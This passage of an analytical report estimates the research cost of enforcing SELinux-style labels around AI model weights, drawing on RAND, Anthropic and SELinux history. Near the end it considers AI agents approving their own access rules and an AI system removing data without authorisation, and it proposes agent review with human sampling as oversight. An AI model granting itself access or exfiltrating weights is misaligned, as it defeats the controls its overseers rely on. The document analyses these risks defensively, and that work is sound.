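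For the weights themselves, RAND (2024) recommended keeping them in a few central places where researchers cannot make their own copies. Researchers would use the weights in one of three ways:

- through reviewed services that return only the model's outputs or similar results
- on a server that runs any code but limits how much data can leave, for example to one gigabyte per researcher per month
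- on an isolated network in a room that no electronic storage may enter or leave

RAND acknowledged that many existing workflows fit none of these options. Popular software for debugging models and studying their internals needs full access to the weights. RAND also proposed giving access to at most 100 people through the server with limited output, 50 on the isolated network, and 20 with the ability to copy weights. Some of its experts wanted access cut to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

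A limit on outgoing data is easier on researchers than a label in one respect, because it applies whatever program is running, so a new script doesn't need a new rule. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced in May 2025 that it had put a preliminary limit of this kind on the systems that hold its model weights. The limit was one of more than 100 controls, including two-person approval for access to weights and a list of software allowed to run on employees' computers. In its longer report on these protections, Anthropic said it might change them as it learned more.

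Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that access to a large model's weights tends to spread because building the model takes many teams. The first line of defence is to give access only to people who need it, and only for as long as they need it. A dedicated team monitors how people use their access and looks for access it can withdraw.

No developer appears to have published a measurement of how much research time its weight security costs.

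### Research work and AI agents

SELinux causes the least trouble when the same programs keep using the same data, but a research engineer's job is largely to change both. In one day an engineer might install a library, write a script that compares two checkpoints, run it on a new dataset and save the results in a new directory. Any of these steps can create a combination of program and data that no rule covers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also note that machine-learning developers use a wide variety of software, and that research environments put functionality and collaboration ahead of prompt security updates. In 2012, when people wrote all the code, Peltier already found SELinux very difficult to manage in research.

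AI agents now write most of the code, at least at Anthropic. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Claude writes 90% of the company's code. LeMagIT's article on Anthropic's filing to go public, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), gives the same figure for Claude's own code. Claude also leads 26% of the company's AI research and development work, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026).

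The volume of work has also grown. Anthropic (2026) merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May and more than 30,000 a day in September. The company now sees its bottleneck as infrastructure "built for human scale", such as the systems that store, build and test code. Anthropic's *Agentic coding is straining CI* describes a 25-fold increase in automated test jobs over six months, during which engineers patched the test-selection service three times before finding a lasting fix. A team that approved SELinux rules by hand would probably fall behind in the same way.

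Agents also make people less likely to know what a program needs. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that, according to the team behind Anthropic's coding agent, nobody keeps a complete mental model of its code. In the Seccomp trial, experienced developers struggled to match system calls to a 115-line program. An engineer requesting a rule for a much larger program written by an agent may have to rely on the agent's explanation of why the program needs the access.

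These figures come from one company that sells coding agents, and its pace may not be typical of other developers.

### An estimate of daily denials

Suppose a developer labels most of its research data and employs 200 research engineers. Each engineer starts 20 new combinations of program and data a day, and 2% of the combinations lack a rule they need. The number of denials per day is then

200 × 20 × 0.02 = 80

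At 45 minutes each, these denials take 60 hours of work a day, or 18 minutes per engineer. All the inputs are invented. Forty-five minutes is longer than the minute or two it takes to apply a known fix, but much shorter than the hours that administrators such as Miller have spent on a single denial.

An average of 18 minutes makes the interruptions sound milder than they would be. If denials occur at random, the chance that an engineer encounters at least one in a day is

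1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

Over a five-day week, with 100 new combinations, the chance rises to 87%.

The engineers can't add rules themselves, so a policy team has to decide each case. If 80 denials arrive each day and the team clears 50, the backlog grows by 30 a day and reaches 600 after 20 working days. The team needs 12 working days to clear that backlog, so an engineer who submits a request then will wait that long for an answer, even if the experiment would take only an afternoon.

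The backlog depends heavily on the 2% figure for combinations that lack a rule. If the figure were 1.25% or lower, there would be at most 50 denials a day and the team could keep up. It could also clear 80 denials a day by hiring, which would require seven or eight full-time specialists if each decision takes 45 minutes.

Each rule a policy team adds helps with later requests only if it also covers new combinations, and broad rules do this more often than narrow ones. A team with a growing backlog therefore has a reason to grant more access than each request needs.

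Agents could increase the number of new combinations, but it is hard to say by how much. If the number grew as fast as Anthropic's merged code changes, it would rise 12-fold. That is probably too high, because many code changes don't affect which files a program reads. Kwa (2026), of the AI evaluation organisation METR, warns that eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research, but estimates that coding agents have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a poll of 130 of the company's research staff, in which the median estimate was a fourfold increase. The table applies these three multiples to the example.

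| New combinations | Denials a day | Total time at 45 minutes each | Time per engineer | Daily growth of the backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 80 | 60 hours | 18 minutes | 30 |
| Twice as many | 160 | 120 hours | 36 minutes | 110 |
| Four times as many | 320 | 240 hours | 1 hour 12 minutes | 270 |
| Twelve times as many | 960 | 720 hours | 3 hours 36 minutes | 910 |

Agents could also reduce the time an engineer spends on each denial. The Next Web reports that when a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer asked Claude to work on the problem while it was happening. An agent that can read the audit log, the policy and the program's source code may well find the cause of most denials in minutes. But with 12 times as many denials, the engineer's time per denial would have to drop from 45 minutes to under 4 to keep the daily total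 at 18 minutes.

A faster diagnosis also does little for the backlog, because someone still has to decide whether the program should have the access.

### How far the comparison with SELinux holds

Most of the evidence about SELinux concerns policies that confine services, such as web servers, in case an attacker takes them over. Labels on weights protect a secret, and could be much less disruptive because a program that never touches the weights doesn't need a rule for them. If only a tenth of the new combinations in the example involved labelled files, there would be 8 denials a day instead of 80, and the policy team would have no backlog. Even with 12 times as much work, there would be 96 a day, only slightly more than the original 80.

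Keeping weights secret is also harder than confining a service, because a program that can read the weights could copy them into an unlabelled file. Sensitivity levels would prevent this, as would the file tracking that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe. But a researcher who tests a checkpoint usually produces scores, charts and logs, all of which would then be as restricted as the weights. The researcher would need someone's approval to share them more widely. Red Hat's warning that its multi-level policy does not suit typical uses probably applies to research as well.

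Labels also don't help if an approved program is badly designed. RAND gives the example of code that returns a single weight on request, which a user can run repeatedly until they have the whole model. SELinux would allow each read because the program has permission to open the file.

Unlike the administrators in the earlier cases, many research engineers also lack root on the shared machines they use, so they couldn't run `setenforce 0`. The rate at which administrators disable SELinux is therefore a poor guide to what these engineers would do. The people who run the machines could still switch it off, and installation guides for computing clusters sometimes include that step. A better comparison for the engineers is the phone manufacturers' policy writers. Google required them to ship phones with enforcement on, and some of them wrote SELinux rules that were too broad.

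The possible loss is also much larger than in the earlier example of a $100,000 break-in. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars and notes that a thief can reproduce its abilities without doing the research. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $500 million and an engineer's time costs $200 an hour. At 250 working days a year, the 60 hours a day in the first estimate would cost $3 million. To break even, the labels would have to reduce the yearly chance of a theft by 0.6 percentage points. With 12 times as many denials at 45 minutes each, they would cost $36 million a year and would have to reduce the chance by 7.2 points. These sums leave out the policy team's salaries and the cost of delayed experiments, which could be the largest item for a company racing its competitors.

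A larger potential loss from theft gives the company a stronger reason to pay for enforcement, but it may not change how an engineer responds when an access denial threatens a deadline. Engineers would deal with denials every week and might never see a theft. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, although RAND had counted at least one leak of a model among the most capable of its time.

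Agents have no close equivalent in the SELinux record. They could clear the backlog if the developer let them approve rules as well as diagnose denials. But if an agent can approve its own requests, the policy is no longer mandatory for that agent. This matters because the threats Brass-Gershovich and colleagues considered include an AI system that removes data without authorisation. A separate agent could review the requests, with people checking a sample of its decisions. The reviewing agent would still need to know who should have access to what, and the interviews by Bauer and colleagues suggest that organisations often don't have this information in one place.

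### Four predictions

The percentages below are rough judgements based on the SELinux record and the differences just described. They assume a developer that employs a few hundred research engineers.

**Enforcing labels on all research work from the first day would produce exceptions with no end date** (about 90% likely). Fedora tried broad enforcement in the Core 2 test, and many of its own developers turned SELinux off. Peltier's group exempted its desktops. This prediction is easy to satisfy, since almost any large organisation has a few such exceptions. It is about 75% likely that, a year after launch, more than a tenth of research machines would be exempt or have rules so broad that the labels hardly restrict them. Android is the main counterexample, but Google introduced enforcement in stages, and phone apps are much easier to group into a shared domain than research programs that need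 the weights.

A rollout that starts in permissive mode with no fixed end date would probably stay there. There is about a 70% chance that most research machines would still be permissive a year later. Kubernetes' guide has told administrators for years to use permissive mode until support improves. Red Hat made its Insights client permissive, then moved it to an unconfined domain rather than gradually tightening its restrictions. However, Google and Fedora's server team both moved from permissive to enforcing mode.

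Fedora's team switched a machine to enforcing mode once it had gone months without a denial, and a research machine would almost never pass that test. With 20 new combinations a day and 2% of them lacking a rule, the chance of going even one month (20 working days) without a denial is 0.98⁴⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. The developer would need a different test, such as a fixed date or an acceptable number of denials per week. Until then, permissive mode would not stop a theft, but its logs could help investigators notice unusual attempts to read the weights.

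Engineers who cannot switch the labels off would press for broader access than they need (about 80% likely), and some would move work to storage without labels (about 60%). In the trial by Shen and colleagues, professionals with ordinary log messages often granted more access than necessary, even though nobody was waiting for them to finish. Research engineers would be waiting for access, and they may stop tolerating interruptions as the denials add up. Employees in Bartsch and Sasse's survey, who could not change permissions either, got around the controls by sharing passwords.

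The evidence about storage is less direct, since no study has observed researchers working under mandatory labels. But RAND expects researchers to copy weights to other servers unless something prevents it, and recommends regular searches for copies that break the rules. A researcher who copies weights probably just wants to finish an experiment, but the copy is as useful to a thief as the original. If the kernel tracked every derived file, moving the work would be harder, and engineers would have more reason to ask for exemptions.

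**A small labelled zone around the weights would be more likely to last than labels on all research data** (about 80%). A platform team would run the few programs that can read the weights, and everyone else would use the weights through those programs. If ten platform engineers each start two new combinations a day and 2% of those lack a rule, there are two denials a week. These engineers know the programs and can fix the policy. Fedora kept enforcement on by default after cutting its policy to nine services, and its proxy servers reached enforcing mode before its more varied application servers. RAND's advice to keep weights in a few central places also supports this design, although RAND based it on security rather than on how long people would tolerate the controls.

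The zone would still hinder researchers. They would encounter fewer denials but would have to ask the platform team whenever they needed the model to do something the existing programs didn't support. People who study a model's internal workings would probably ask most often, because their tools need full access to the weights. At a developer with 200 engineers, RAND's limit of 100 people on the server with limited output would prevent half of them from running their own code on the weights. If the platform team took weeks to add a function, researchers would press for direct access, and the zone could grow until it resembled the broad rollout it was meant to avoid. The developer would therefore have to pay for enough platform engineers to keep up with requests.

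### Measures that would show a rollout failing

A developer can test these predictions with records that SELinux and an ordinary request system already produce. Each measure has a weakness, so the developer would need several.

| Measure | Sign of failure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of hosts in enforcing mode | It stalls or falls after launch | A host can be enforcing while its research programs run unconfined |
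| Number and age of exceptions | The number rises every month, or many exceptions are older than 90 days | One broad rule can replace many exceptions and make the number fall |
| Time to resolve a denial | The slowest tenth take longer than a typical experiment | Engineers may stop reporting the difficult cases |
| Number of people and programs that can read the weights | It grows faster than the work that needs them | Hundreds of scripts can share one domain and count as a single program |
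| Copies of weights found outside labelled storage | Searches keep finding new ones | A search may miss copies in an unfamiliar format |

The share of enforcing hosts should be calculated out of all the machines the developer owns, not just those that report their status, because in Red Hat's Insights outage an SELinux denial kept the affected machines from reporting.

The number of denials is a poor measure by itself. It falls when the policy improves, but it also falls when engineers get too much access or take their work elsewhere. If denials drop by half while work on labelled data stays the same and the number of programs that can read the weights doesn't grow, the policy has probably improved. If work on labelled data also drops by half, engineers may be avoiding the labels.

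The developer should set the thresholds before launch, and someone outside the rollout team should report the results. Otherwise the team could decide that a growing list of exceptions is acceptable.

A backlog would be visible within a week. In the first estimate, 150 requests are waiting by then, and a new request takes three working days to reach the front of the queue. Before blocking anything, the developer could also measure the least certain number in the estimate, the share of new combinations of program and data that lack a rule. It could run one research team's machines in permissive mode for a few weeks, count the distinct denials and divide by the number of new combinations. If the share were well above 1.25% and the policy team could handle only 50 requests a day, the developer would have to label less data or hire more specialists before it started enforcing.
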